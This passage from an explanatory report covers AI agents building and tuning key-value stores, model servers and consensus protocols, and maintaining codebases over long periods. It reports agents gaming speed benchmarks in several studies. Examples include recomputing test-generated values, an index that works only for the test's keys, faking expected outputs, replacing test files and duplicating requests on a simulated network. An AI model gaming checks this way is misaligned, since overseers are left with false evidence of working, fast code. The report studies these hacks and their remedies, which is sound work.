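A correct program can still be slow, as the code generated by Carlini's C compiler was, so the builders of the nine-machine store would also have to tune it for speed. Agents can try many more designs than an engineer has time for, but in their search for speed they also find unwritten rules that a faster program can break.

### Throughput, latency and the slow tail

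Throughput is the number of requests a service completes per second, and latency is the time one request takes. Suppose that out of 100 gets, 98 take 2 milliseconds and two take 500. The mean latency is (98 × 2 + 2 × 500) / 100 = 11.96 milliseconds, which is far from both the fast and the slow latencies. Engineers also measure tail latency, the latency of the slowest requests, usually as a percentile. The 90th percentile here is 2 milliseconds, because at least 90% of the gets finish within that time, but the 99th is 500. If a web page needs 50 gets, the chance that at least one is slow is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

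Improving one measure can worsen another. If the store sends writes to its replicas in batches, throughput may rise, but the first write in each batch must wait for the rest. Accepting more requests also helps only up to a point. *Auriga* (2026), which uses agents to tune a type of blockchain (a ledger replicated on many machines), describes how throughput rises with load to a peak and then collapses. Where the drop is steep, its agents search for the peak in small steps, since a large step could miss it and make a good configuration look poor.

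An agent can learn from any one of these numbers that a change helped, but not why. If the store's throughput falls, reads may be going to disk because the cache is too small, or threads may be waiting for the same lock. These problems need different repairs but can produce the same score.

### A new store for every workload

Jitskit, which a team at UC Berkeley presented in May 2026, has agents write a key-value store from scratch for one particular use. Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026), in *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, argue that general-purpose stores are slower than they need to be, because they include machinery that many customers never use. Jitskit starts from three cards:

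| Card | Contents of the sample card |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Reads return the latest write, and never a half-written value. |
| Environment | 64 virtual processors, fast disks and a memory budget of 8 GB |
| Workload | 250 million keys with 100-byte values; half reads and half writes, mostly to popular keys |

The agents then work in rounds:

1. A planner reads the cards and the results so far, and proposes a design.
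2. A coder turns the design into a complete program.
3. The harness tests whether the program is correct and, if it passes, measures its speed.
4. A critic works out which design choices explain the measurements and advises the planner.
5. Every few rounds, an auditor searches the code for cheating and adds tests that later versions must pass.

Jitskit ran 50 rounds for each store, using Claude Opus 4.7. On all 18 specifications, its store beat the best established system in the comparison, by up to 4.6 times. Each store took less than 12 hours, and the median cost was $63. Claude Code used the same model and number of rounds but had no planner, critic or auditor, and it either cheated or produced slower stores.

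These are all single-node stores, with no replicas, shards or network between machines. Liu and colleagues chose them partly because they could check a store's answers by comparing bytes. The crash guarantee is also weaker than the nine-machine store's. A Jitskit store may lose recent writes in a crash, but if it keeps a write, it must also keep all earlier writes from the same thread.

The speed came mainly from choosing known techniques to suit each workload. The largest gain was on a workload with 95% writes, where Jitskit gave each thread its own log. Two of the established systems, FASTER and F2, append every write to one shared log, so 16 threads contend for it. On a recorded workload from Twitter, which left less room for tailoring, Jitskit beat FASTER by only 7%.

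The comparison also favors Jitskit because its stores did less. FASTER continually reclaims space from old data, but none of Jitskit's stores did, because their logs didn't fill up during a 30-second test. Several would eventually reach a fixed size limit and shut down, and one would silently overwrite old keys. Another dropped a write if it found no room after checking 64 slots. Fixing these problems would probably make the stores somewhat slower.

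### Four failures and their remedies

One early store ran out of memory within 30 seconds. Its card specified a memory budget of 8 GB, and the agent built an index that used all of it, leaving none for requests in progress or the operating system. An engineer would have left some room without being told. Liu and colleagues added a headroom field to the card, and the same agent then left about 15% of the memory free.

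A second store recomputed values instead of storing them, a trick that Krentsel and colleagues described as a requirement gap. In the sample card, 250 million values of 100 bytes each take up 25 GB. Less than a third of them fit in 8 GB of memory, so a store that keeps the full values must often read from disk. But the benchmark generated each value from its key and a small seed, so it is enough to store a 16-byte seed for each key. The seeds take up 4 GB and the 8-byte keys another 2 GB, so the store needs no disk reads for values, which helps explain why it ran about six times faster.

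The remedy is to give the values random content that changes with every run and that the store can't compute. Liu and colleagues also recommend restarting the store and putting it under memory pressure during tests.

The third failure was an index that worked only for the test's keys. A store normally uses a hash function to scatter keys across the slots of its index, but this one used the remainder after dividing the key by the number of slots. With eight slots, keys 0 to 7 each get their own slot, but keys 5 and 13 share slot 5. The test's keys were consecutive whole numbers, so they never collided. With most real keys, the store would have silently returned wrong data.

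Jitskit's auditor caught this by shuffling the keys in a way that the coding agent couldn't see. The next version needed a real hash function, which reduced throughput by 17%. But if a customer's keys are consecutive numbers, the builder can state that on the workload card, and the simple index then counts as a legitimate optimization instead of cheating.

In the fourth case, the agent stopped attempting new designs at round 22 of 50, though it kept submitting versions. It wrote that every substantial change had made the store slower, failed a test or timed out. Liu and colleagues rewrote the prompt to encourage exploration and explain that failed attempts carried no penalty. In a later run, the agent found a faster design, but one run isn't enough to show that the new prompt was the reason.

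Other violations were too rare for an auditor to find by reading the code. One store let a thread overwrite a value in place with another of the same length. Readers checked a version marker to detect changes to a value while they copied it, but an overwrite of equal length didn't change the marker. A reader could therefore return half of the old value and half of the new one. This happened about once in 225 million reads, so a test needs roughly 675 million reads for a 95% chance of detecting it. Ten audits missed the bug, and the large-scale correctness test found it. The fix was to allow in-place overwrites only when the new value is shorter, which always changes the marker.

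### Measurements that explain a slowdown

Jitskit's harness also reports what Liu and colleagues call leading indicators, such as cache hits, waiting for locks, disk activity and memory traffic. For instance, if the cache discards many values and few reads find their data there, the critic can conclude that the popular data don't fit and suggest compressing them. To measure how much the indicators help, the researchers ran Jitskit on one workload with and without them.

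| Store | 8 GB of memory | 16 GB of memory |
|---|---|---|
| FASTER | 0.93 | 1.23 |
| Jitskit, overall score only | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Jitskit, with leading indicators | 2.14 | 1.36 |

*Throughput in millions of operations per second.*

When given only the overall score, the agents settled on a design much like FASTER's, but slower. Dividing the work into roles mattered much less. A coder alone reached 1.93 million operations per second, adding a planner raised this to 2.13 million, and adding a critic raised it to 2.14 million. According to the paper, the critic mainly carries correctness rules from one round to the next.

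*PerfAgent* (2026) gives a step-by-step example of such feedback. After every attempt, its agent receives a new report from a profiler, a tool that measures where a program spends its time. On one task, the agent's first change made the program 1.40 times as fast as the original, and the second raised this to 2.36 times. The profiler still showed a lot of time going to work that neither change could remove. The agent then found an improvement in a different layer of the software, using the same approach as a human expert.

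Finding the cause of a slowdown is harder when a request passes through several services. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) slowed down seven such systems, for example by making services exchange too many small messages, and asked agents to restore the speed. The best of nine setups averaged 42.0%, the score an agent would get for cutting mean latency to 158 milliseconds after the slowdown had raised it from 100 to 200.

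The most common failure was a correct change that made no measurable difference, which usually meant the agent had worked on the wrong part. Giving agents a profiling tool raised the share of attempts with any improvement from 45.6% to 58.5%. The study didn't include the leading models from Anthropic or OpenAI, which might do better. Still, the nine-machine store is more like these systems than like Jitskit's, because the latency of a put depends on the leader, the network and at least one other replica.

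### Eleven models build a server

In November 2026, *ServerBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a larger tuning job. Agents had to build a server that runs a language model and answers requests, starting from a minimal version. They had eight hours for each of three deployments, which differed in the language model and the graphics processors (GPUs) that ran it. The test replayed recorded sessions of coding agents, in which many requests can't start until an earlier answer arrives.

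The score combines throughput, latency and cost by dividing the money a server earns by the cost of its GPUs. Each completed request earns a fixed price per token, but only if the first token arrives in time and the rest follow quickly enough. Agents also choose how many sessions to serve at once, and taking on too many makes requests miss their deadlines. With Qwen3.5 9B, Claude Sonnet 5.5's server produced $6.42 worth of tokens per dollar of GPU cost, but only 68% of that value met the deadlines. Claude Opus 5.5's server produced $5.56, of which 79% met the deadlines, so Opus scored higher, at 4.40 to Sonnet's 4.34.

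| Language model served | Runs verified | Runs above the best baseline | Best baseline | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma E4B | 9 of 11 | 6 | 0.61 | 2.97 (Sonnet 5.5) |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 7 of 11 | 4 | 1.62 | 4.40 (Opus 5.5) |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 6 of 11 | 3 | 1.47 | 2.64 (Opus 5.5) |

The baselines are vLLM and SGLang, two widely used servers. In 22 of the 33 runs, the agents produced a server that passed independent checks, and 13 of those servers beat the stronger baseline. Only Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra beat it in all three deployments.

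This is a much better result than agents achieved in July on a similar benchmark, *InferenceBench* (2026), where they had two hours to speed up a server. They listed many suitable techniques, but nearly all chose the same existing framework and made limited improvements. Newer models and the longer time limit may both have contributed to the difference.

### What the failed servers had in common

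Most of the 11 failed runs had problems in code that the agents hadn't tested properly. Qwen3.8-Max, for example, tightened the rule for admitting requests to keep responses fast, then tested only a short prompt and a replay that completed 11 requests. Under the new rule, prompts of certain lengths could never start, even on an idle server, and the final test stalled on a 315,000-token prompt. Kimi K3 fixed a numerical error and retested a long prompt on a fresh server. But its cache crashed when the same opening text was stored twice, which a test with a single prompt couldn't show.

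In 8 of the 11 failures, a related symptom had appeared before the agent submitted its server, so better testing could have saved some of these runs. In runs that at least doubled the baseline, 49% of the design changes that agents kept had improved results on relevant tests, compared with 25% in failed runs. This is only a correlation, since a stronger model may both test more carefully and write better code.

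In one successful run, Opus 5.5 tested its change more carefully. It had added code that paused requests and later restored their data from a cache. This code would rarely run under normal conditions, so the agent made the cache much smaller to force it to run. The test exposed wrong answers caused by uninitialized memory, a bug that was older than the new code. The agent fixed the bug and repeated the test. Fault injection also makes rare conditions common enough to test.

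The choice of test data also matters. Opus 5 tested a technique in which the server guesses several upcoming tokens and checks them together. It used random text, saw no benefit and dropped the technique. Zhong and colleagues later restarted the agent twice from the same point and gave it measurements from its server's real replies in only one run. The agent adopted the technique only in that run, and its server earned 13% to 31% more.

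A realistic test can still mislead if the agent runs it only once. An Opus 5.5 server for Qwen3.8 27B scored 2.99 during development and 0.48 in the final test, with the same code. The development test happened to start with an unusually light load, lighter than about 96% of the alternatives. The researchers checked 128 alternatives in under eight seconds. The 2.64 in the table comes from another submission, because the researchers report the best verified submission for each model.

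In some ways, ServerBench is closer to the nine-machine store than Jitskit is, because ServerBench's servers must schedule overlapping requests and keep tail latency low. But a model server that crashes can restart without losing any customer data.

### Speed that disappears on new inputs

Speed targets lead to reward hacking in many kinds of software. In *PERFOPT-Bench*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked agents to speed up 12 C programs. Some results appeared to be hundreds of times faster, up to 493 times. The researchers found that agents had produced the expected answers without doing the work, or had replaced files that the test relied on. They list seven such cheats, of which they discarded one and had agents redo the other six tasks under stricter rules. The new results ranged from no gain to 13 times faster. In another example, Burgelin and colleagues' agents exploited a simulated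 network by duplicating requests.

Cui and colleagues note that fitting a program to its expected use can be good engineering. They suggest checking whether the program stays fast when the test data is replaced with equivalent data. *SpecBench* (2026) measures this by comparing the speedup on a public test with the speedup on a private one. It counts a hack when the public score improves but the private one doesn't, and finds that such hacks are pervasive.

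Telling an agent that a hidden benchmark exists can help. Luu's *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore* describes an agent that worked for a month on a program that searches for text patterns. The program became heavily fitted to a public benchmark, and it improved on other inputs only after the agent was warned about a hidden one. The improvement was large, but *The benchmarkpocalypse*, also by Luu, reports that the program was still four times slower than the leading program on the hidden tests that seemed to matter.

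A stricter remedy is to demand a proof that the fast version always gives the same answer as the slow one. Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, had GPT-5.6 Sol do this in Lean. The old code serves as the specification, so nobody has to write one. The agent wrote and proved faster versions of 156 of 189 small functions. It also rewrote 92 functions in 17 larger applications. Those functions ran 1.86 times as fast on average, but the applications ran only 1.12 times as fast. Amdahl's law predicts roughly this result if the rewritten functions had taken up 23% of the original running time.

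The applications were Lean translations of existing programs, and even after tuning they typically ran at about 15% of the originals' speed. The method also excludes functions that read from disks or networks. In the nine-machine store, it could protect the function that maps keys to shards, but not the code that determines when a write is safe.

### Is tuning now a strength?

There is good evidence that agents are strong at searching for faster designs. In addition to Jitskit and ServerBench, *AI-Driven Research at Berkeley* reports results on ten research problems in areas such as networking and databases. Most of the solutions took less than eight hours and cost less than $30 to find. Jitskit typically spent $63 to build and measure 50 versions of a store, which an engineer could hardly do for that amount.

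Liu and colleagues, by contrast, call specification the bottleneck. They argue that every new speed target exposes another unwritten rule, so people spend the time they save on coding closing loopholes. They catalog nine hacks from the stores that Jitskit built for four workloads, and say that making the tests measure what people actually meant took the most effort, though they don't give the hours. LMSYS's *Agent-Assisted SGLang Development* (2026) describes a similar shift, in which agents run more experiments but also produce more plausible-looking changes that people must review. Agents don't always supply the evidence for that review. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study in which agents explained how the change had been validated for 45.7% of their proposed speed improvements, compared with 63.6% for people.

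Both claims can be true, since finding a fast design is a separate task from knowing that it is acceptable. But the number of loopholes may be limited. Random values and shuffled keys would block several of Jitskit's hacks at once, and a team could reuse both techniques for every later store. ServerBench banned many shortcuts in advance and tested the servers on new sessions, and 13 runs still beat the baselines. Agents can evidently make a service faster within the rules when somebody has written the rules and built tests to enforce them.

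Some rules for the nine-machine store are easy to foresee. An agent could speed up puts by replying before the data reach a disk, or speed up gets by letting any replica answer alone. The builders can forbid both, and test for them by cutting the power and delaying messages. Other rules are easier to miss. An agent could free memory for the cache by discarding, after one second, the identifiers that let the store recognize a resent put. The benchmark would run faster, but if a client resent a put two seconds later, the store would treat it as new.

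## A new consensus protocol in 24 hours, step by step

Jitskit's stores each ran on one machine. In a replicated store, a put also has to wait for messages between machines, so making puts much faster can require changing the consensus protocol. In October 2026, Burgelin and colleagues described how agents had designed a new consensus protocol and how much effort each step took. The protocol was for a key-value store with replicas in distant parts of the world, where one message can take tens of milliseconds and a write needs several in a row. The store had to be linearizable, like the nine-machine store.

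### An agent with only a codebase

In a simpler first setup, the researchers gave Codex, running GPT-6.1 Sol, a three-sentence prompt and the code of SwiftPaxos, a fast published protocol. The prompt asked for 20 rounds of search and a protocol that survives the crash of any minority of replicas. A new version counted as progress only if either the mean or the 99th-percentile latency improved by at least 1% and the other got worse by no more than 0.2%.

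Most of the improvement came in the first two rounds, from established techniques such as placing the leader better. After that, the agent mainly tried batching, more compact messages and caching, which helped little. Its best version had a mean latency of 179.87 milliseconds, 8% lower than SwiftPaxos's 196.16, and its 99th-percentile latency was 3% lower.

Candidates from rounds 3 to 14 also had a serious defect that could stop them from serving clients even though a majority of replicas was still running. The bugs were in fairly routine code for registering clients, transferring data during recovery and managing connections. The agent rewrote the whole protocol in every round, so it had many chances to get these parts wrong.

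A trial with another mode of SkyDiscover, the framework that includes IDS, went worse. This mode relies on tests instead of proofs. The researchers asked for 20 rounds, but after about 11.5 hours and 486 million tokens, the agents were still repairing their first candidate. Some client requests never completed, so the researchers stopped the trial without a full latency measurement.

These trials show that a capable model can struggle with this task, but they don't measure how much a better harness helps. Burgelin and colleagues say the Codex run is not a controlled comparison. The agent could search for papers, but its codebase didn't include the two protocols the later design relied on most.

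### Three additions to the harness

The researchers then built a harness on top of Codex, with the same model, and added three things.

The first was a knowledge base drawn from 22 papers on consensus. An AI drafted the notes, and the researchers checked and corrected them against the papers. An index connects 24 concepts to examples from real protocols. Each example has a card describing its messages and assumptions, how it recovers from failures and what keeps it safe. If an agent wants fewer replicas to confirm each write, for instance, the cards can help it work out whether a new leader could still find that write after a crash.

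The second was a code skeleton that handles networking, clients and benchmarks, so the agent writes only what is specific to its protocol. Any part the agent hasn't written yet returns an error. Otherwise, an unfinished candidate could have fallen back on a default leader or quorum and produced a meaningless speed measurement. The harness also crash-tests each candidate that is fast enough. It kills replicas until a bare majority is left, and throughput has to return to 90% of its earlier level.

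The third was a framework for the proof assistant Lean, with a definition of linearizability, a model of messages and timeouts, and worked examples from five existing protocols. The agent describes how a replica responds to each message, much as it would in pseudocode, then tries to prove that every possible run is linearizable.

In each round, the agent picked an earlier version, guessed what was slowing it down and looked for a remedy in the knowledge base. It recorded what it had learned even when the remedy failed. Proofs took a lot of effort, so the agent attempted one only for the final version.

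### How the new protocol reads and writes

The final protocol, A-greement, gets much of its speed from letting a nearby replica answer reads alone. In the nine-machine store, C could return an old value when it did this, because a write could complete without reaching it. A-greement lets a replica answer alone only if it is a designated responder for that key and holds leases from a majority. A write completes only when a majority of replicas and all the key's responders have accepted it, so C can't miss a completed write if it is a responder.

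This rule slows down writes, which have to wait for the most distant responder. *Bodega* (Hu, Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2025) describes this delay as unavoidable for any protocol that allows such reads. The paper's protocol, also called Bodega, uses the same rule and is one of the two protocols A-greement is mainly based on.

Reads can also be delayed when a responder has accepted a write but has no confirmation that the write has completed. If it returns the old value, the answer may be stale, and if it returns the new one, a later read elsewhere may still return the old one. The responder therefore normally holds the read until it has more information. A-greement reduces the total delay by treating keys differently depending on how often clients use them.

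| Keys | Route of a write | Reads while a write is pending |
|---|---|---|
| Hot (used most) | Client, leader, replicas, completion owner, client | The completion owner keeps answering. |
| Ordinary | Client, leader, replicas, client | Responders wait. |
| Cold (used least) | Client, a fixed majority of replicas, client | Members of that majority wait. |

The completion owner is a responder that the protocol usually places near a hot key's readers. Suppose A is the leader, B is the completion owner, all three replicas are responders, and a client changes x from 0 to 1:

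1. The client sends the write to A, which passes it to B and C.
2. A and C accept the write and tell B. B stores it too, but doesn't announce that it has accepted it.
3. The write can't complete without B's acceptance, so B can safely keep answering reads with 0.
4. Once B has heard from both of the others, it switches to answering with 1. Only then does it announce its acceptance, and it confirms the write to the client after carrying it out.

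In Bodega, only the leader can keep answering in this way. A-greement lets any responder do it.

For ordinary keys, the replicas send their acceptances directly to the client, which counts them. This saves one message delay. For cold keys, which clients seldom use, the client also bypasses the leader, so a write can complete in a single round trip. If two clients write to the same cold key at once, the leader has to settle the order, which takes longer, but such conflicts should be rare.

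A planner assigns the keys and roles before the store starts, using a sample of traffic and measured network delays. It doesn't revise them while the store runs. If traffic changes, the store may slow down, but its answers remain correct. Most of A-greement's mechanisms come from published protocols, which the agent mainly combined and adapted.

### Faster on average, slower in the tail

The researchers compared A-greement with four other protocols on a computing cluster that imitated the delays between cloud regions. These are the averages for six deployments with five or nine replicas:

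| Workload | A-greement | SwiftPaxos | Bodega |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% writes | 101.0 / 186.3 | 115.1 / 163.7 | 144.9 / 262.8 |
| 5% writes | 46.2 / 169.2 | 115.1 / 163.7 | 69.3 / 242.1 |
| Reads only | 34.0 / 56.3 | 115.1 / 163.5 | 34.0 / 56.3 |

*Mean / 99th-percentile latency in milliseconds.*

When 5% of requests were writes, A-greement's mean latency was 33.3% lower than the best alternative's. When 50% were writes, its mean latency was 12.2% lower than the best alternative's, but its 99th-percentile latency was 13.8% higher than SwiftPaxos's.

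A-greement's average for that workload combines reads that took 56.5 milliseconds with writes that took 145.4, while SwiftPaxos took about 115 for either. If those latencies held as the mix of reads and writes changed, SwiftPaxos would have the lower average once writes made up more than about 66% of requests. A service that mostly records events would therefore probably do better with SwiftPaxos.

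The averages leave out the six deployments with 13 or 17 replicas, where some of the other protocols became overloaded. This doesn't seem intended to hide bad results, since A-greement had the lowest mean latency with 50% writes in all 12 deployments. It is less clear how well the other protocols ran, because an AI agent had moved them into the shared framework and a mistake there could have slowed them down. The researchers also turned off an optional feature of Bodega that they had found unsafe.

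### Where the tokens went

The search and the final proof took about 24 hours, used 778 million tokens, and cost an estimated $199. The search alone used 68 million tokens. The SkyDiscover trial used about seven times as many without finishing its first candidate.

| Step | Tokens (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Formalization and proof | 710.3 | 91.2% |
| Research, design and coding | 31.8 | 4.1% |
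| Speed tests | 14.2 | 1.8% |
| Crash tests | 10.6 | 1.4% |
| Reports and managing context | 11.5 | 1.5% |

The proof used most of the tokens but cost only about $181, assuming tokens cost the same at every step, so halving its token use would have saved about $91.

Leaving the proof until the end also saved tokens. Ten candidates reached speed tests, and proving all of them at the same number of tokens each would have taken about 7.1 billion. But a late proof has little influence on the design. IDS succeeded far more often when it could change its code during the proof, though it was working on different protocols.

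The agent rejected the other ten ideas before implementing them. In round 3, it planned to remove a delay, but measured the existing protocol and found that the delay didn't occur. In round 5, it calculated that even the best possible saving would be too small to count as progress. Rejecting these two ideas still took 7.36 million tokens, or 11% of the search's total. In round 9, a change reduced the number of acknowledgment messages as intended, but clients didn't get their answers any sooner.

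Failed ideas could still be useful later. The agent rejected round 13's idea of sending a read to two responders and using the first valid answer. In round 14, it combined this idea with different rules for completing writes to different keys. The result passed all 27 crash tests, and no later round replaced it.

The $199 doesn't include building the harness, the earlier trials or the researchers' time. It is a reasonable estimate of what another run might cost a team that already has the harness and the experts.

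### What people had to do

Before the search, people decided which failures the protocol had to tolerate, what counted as correct and which workloads mattered. They also checked the knowledge base. During the search, they could inspect the agent's work and redirect it before it wasted many tokens, although a fixed budget reduced the need for this.

The clearest case for human judgment came afterward, when the researchers removed one of the agent's optimizations before the final evaluation. The agent had made clients send the same request twice to the same replica, over two network connections, and use whichever copy arrived first. The benchmark gave every message its own random delay, so sending two copies made a short delay more likely. If delays varied evenly by up to 10 milliseconds in either direction, the faster copy would arrive 3.3 milliseconds earlier on average than a single message.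 On a real network, messages sent together to the same place usually have similar delays, so most of this gain would disappear.

They had already told the agent that it would face separate hidden tests. This discouraged it from writing special code for particular workloads, but hidden tests can't expose a shortcut if they use the same unrealistic network. Banning duplicate requests would also have been wrong. A-greement still sends some reads to two replicas, which can help on a real network because one may be waiting for a write while the other isn't.

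People also found inefficiencies that the agent had left in place. For example, after a change of leader, A-greement unnecessarily and permanently stops using its fast route for cold keys. The researchers didn't fix this because they wanted to evaluate a protocol close to the one the agent had designed.

The proof also needed human review to check that the Lean model matched the protocol and its 8,300 lines of Go. The agent sometimes copied incidental details of the code into the model, which made the proof longer without making the model more accurate. *Hydrozoan* made a similar review easier by keeping the definitions and the statements to be proved in separate files from the proofs, and by using a script to reject unfinished proofs.

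The two-connection trick supports the researchers' view that such a project needs a consensus expert, since someone who knew less about networks might have accepted the trick as a clever optimization. But the researchers didn't test the harness with anyone who lacked that expertise, so they can't show how much worse the result would have been.

### A flaw in a published protocol

While building the Lean examples, the agent found four flaws in existing protocols that, as far as the researchers know, nobody had reported. One is in an optional feature of Bodega that shortens how long responders hold reads. Replicas notify one another when they accept a write, and a responder that has been notified by a majority may return the new value early, but the leader returns only values it has committed.

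Each rule seems reasonable, but together they can break linearizability. Suppose A is the leader, B is a responder, and the key k is empty:

1. A client asks to set k to 7, and all three replicas accept the write.
2. The replies from B and C to A are late, so A hasn't committed the write.
3. B has learned that a majority accepted the write, so it answers a read with 7.
4. The reader then asks A, which answers that k is empty.

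The second read starts after the first has finished, so it would be wrong for k to be empty again. No replica crashed and no lease expired. Hu and colleagues had published a proof and a formal specification of Bodega, but these evidently didn't prevent the error. One of the EPFL researchers had already noticed the problem, but the agent found it without a hint.

Another flaw is the same resent-put problem as in the nine-machine store, this time in real code. When a write times out, Bodega's client resends it with a new identifier, so the store can execute it twice. The other two flaws are in optimizations of another protocol, EPaxos, and can make replicas execute conflicting commands in opposite orders.

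Borrowing from published work can also import its mistakes. A-greement inherited one of Bodega's flaws, and people removed it before the final evaluation.

### From the protocol to the nine-machine store

A-greement would still need a lot of work before it could run the nine-machine store. In the final crash tests, the researchers stopped the leader of a five-replica group and then a second replica. Throughput returned to 90% of its original level within about three seconds each time, but the crashed replicas never came back.

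The protocol assumes that replicas don't restart, and they keep accepted writes only in memory. A power cut to the whole group would erase every confirmed write. Saving writes to disk before confirming them would probably add little latency compared with messages between continents, but it would need new recovery code, tests and proofs. The set of replicas is also fixed, so an operator can't replace a dead machine with a new one.

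The proof covers safety but not liveness, even though many of the candidates in the first Codex run could stop answering clients. Each speed test ran on an imitation network and measured ten seconds of traffic, which is too short to reveal a slow memory leak or the effect of gradually changing traffic.

The study also used only one group of replicas, so it didn't test sharding. A-greement's local reads would make it harder to move a shard to another group. If a majority of the old group deleted the shard while one responder was cut off from the others, that responder could keep giving old values to clients that hadn't seen the new configuration until its leases expired. The controller would therefore have to wait for every responder to confirm the deletion, or for the leases to expire, before letting the new group accept writes.

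## Changing the same codebase for months

The agents that designed A-greement finished in about 24 hours and never had to change it while customers depended on it. The builders of a working service have to make such changes for years. Suppose the builders of the nine-machine store let clients set an expiry time on a put. Puts without one must still last forever. The new code must read values that the old code wrote to disk, which have no expiry field, and accept requests from client software that hasn't been updated.

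### How small risks add up

Regressions, changes that break something that used to work, were a problem late in Carlini's C compiler project, and they become more likely the longer a project continues. If each change independently has probability p of breaking something without anyone noticing, the chance that none of n changes does so is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1%, that chance is about 37% for 100 changes and about 0.004% for 1,000.

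If a new test suite catches nine in ten of the breakages that previously went unnoticed, p falls to 0.1% and the chance of making 100 changes without an unnoticed breakage rises to 90%. For the same chance over 1,000 changes, p would have to be about 1 in 9,500. Even at that rate, a company that merges 30,000 changes a day, as Anthropic did in September 2026, would have about three unnoticed breakages a day across its software.

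### Five months at Cockroach Labs

*Five months treating bugs like patients* (Storm and Shamim, 2026) describes how Cockroach Labs used agents to develop MOLT, a set of tools for moving data into its distributed SQL database, CockroachDB. A subtle bug in MOLT could corrupt a customer's data, so Storm and Shamim wanted to avoid merging bad code, even if this made the agents ten times slower.

They modeled the process on a teaching hospital, where staff of uneven ability do high-stakes work with mandatory handoffs and second opinions. Each bug report or feature request is a patient, and merging the finished change discharges it. Agents with titles such as Triage Nurse, Fellow, Review Attending and Discharge Nurse handle successive stages. Reviewers must examine a plan for every patient before any agent writes code. GitHub labels record each patient's progress, and adding one starts the next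 stage.

Other agents look after the hospital itself. A Charge Nurse checks for stuck work every 30 minutes, and Infection Control can stop everything if the main copy of the code breaks. A Safety Department reviews the process weekly and after incidents.

In April 2026, people asked for MOLT to support IBM's Db2 database. A planning agent divided the request into 15 parts and worked out which depended on which. The agents later split two of these parts and reported about a dozen problems in their own work, including an error in converting data types. They merged 27 pull requests after reviewers had sent work back 55 times, or about twice per merged pull request.

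The Db2 work took less than two days and $4,172 in tokens, and no person wrote any of the code. Adding Oracle support in 2024 had taken nine months and about $160,000 of engineering time. That is about 38 times the token bill, but the bill leaves out the cost of building the hospital and the time people spent running it. The agents could also learn from MOLT's existing code for Oracle and other databases.

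People still chose the feature, designed the stages and decided how much speed to give up for quality. The agents escalated nine Db2 issues, two of them to a person.

Over the five months, the hospital processed more than a million lines of code. Cockroach Labs says the agents merged more than 1,200 pull requests and the team later undid seven of them. This is about one in 170, a good result for agents working on a commercial product. But that count leaves out bugs that were fixed with a further change and bugs that nobody has noticed. A mistake in converting a rare type of date, for instance, could stay hidden until a customer with such dates migrates.

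MOLT's Verify feature compares the data before and after a move. But the agents wrote the Db2 versions of both Verify and the code that moves the data, so the same misunderstanding could have led to errors in both. The company is also reporting on its own work, in a post that promotes its product. Its figures are good evidence that agents can keep changing a real codebase, but weaker evidence of how many faults the agents leave behind.

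### Benchmarks of repeated change

*SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) gave agents release notes for a Python project and asked them to turn one release into the next. On average, each of the 48 tasks requires changes to 21 files and comes with 874 tests, about 793 of which check that old features still work. An agent can get partial credit for new features, but it scores zero on a task if any test of the old features fails.

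GPT-5.2 completed 23% of the tasks, compared with 73% on SWE-bench Verified, where each task is a single fix. According to the paper's summary, the best model, GPT-5.4, completed 25%. The paper also reports 39.6% for GLM-4.7 with one harness, but this figure is doubtful because, according to the researchers, every combination of model and harness failed on the same 64% or so of the tasks, so no model could have completed more than about 36%.

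*SWE-EVO* starts every task from code that people wrote, so agents never have to deal with the consequences of their own earlier decisions. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents extend their own code across 36 problems, divided into 196 steps called checkpoints. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files. Later checkpoints add two more languages, searches based on the structure of the code, automatic fixes and another three languages. An agent that builds Python into every part of its first version will have a lot to rewrite. Each checkpoint starts a new session, in which the agent can see its earlier code but not its earlier conversation or the tests.

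These are the best runs of five models on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard in late November 2026, which didn't yet include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra:

| Model | All tests, old and new | All new tests | Main new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% |
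| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.4% |

*Share of checkpoints at which the program passed.*

Regressions and leftover errors explain only part of these low scores. GPT-6 Astra failed at least one new test at 68.4% of checkpoints, often on a detail that the examples didn't show. It passed all the new tests at the other 31.6%, but failed an old test at about half of those. It fully passed 32 of the 196 checkpoints, up from 29 for GPT-5.5, which is a smaller gain than on many other coding benchmarks.

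Agents rarely notice earlier mistakes in the code they are extending. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) tested ten agents on 73 features, each developed over 2 to 10 stages. In the stages after a failure, the agents missed the earlier error about 95% of the time, and their tests seldom covered earlier stages. Cockroach Labs' agents did report some of their own errors, perhaps because other agents were assigned to look for them.

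A falling score doesn't necessarily mean that the code is getting worse. *Agentic Software* (2026) cites EvoClaw, a benchmark on which success fell from more than 80% to at most 38% when agents had to keep building on earlier changes. But *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) points out that the result of a later task depends on both the task's difficulty and the code the agent starts from. Researchers could separate the two by giving the same late task to agents starting from different codebases. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) separates some of the causes by giving agents 20 requests in turn and, after each one, rerunning the hidden tests for every request so far. The reruns show whether an error was there from the start or is a later regression, and when an agent repairs it.

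Agents can make steady progress when they inherit good checks along with the code. *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026) describes Genesis, a system in which each agent passes the next its code, rules for each directory and runnable tests. Its agents built software for WebGL, a standard for graphics in web browsers. They caused regressions along the way, but the software eventually passed 2,017 of 2,019 pages of conformance tests, which already existed, as they did for SQLite.

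### Does the code get harder to change?

Code can pass its tests while becoming harder to work with. Orlanski and colleagues measure this partly through cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function and rises with every decision the function makes. They give each function a weight:

weight = complexity × √(lines of code).

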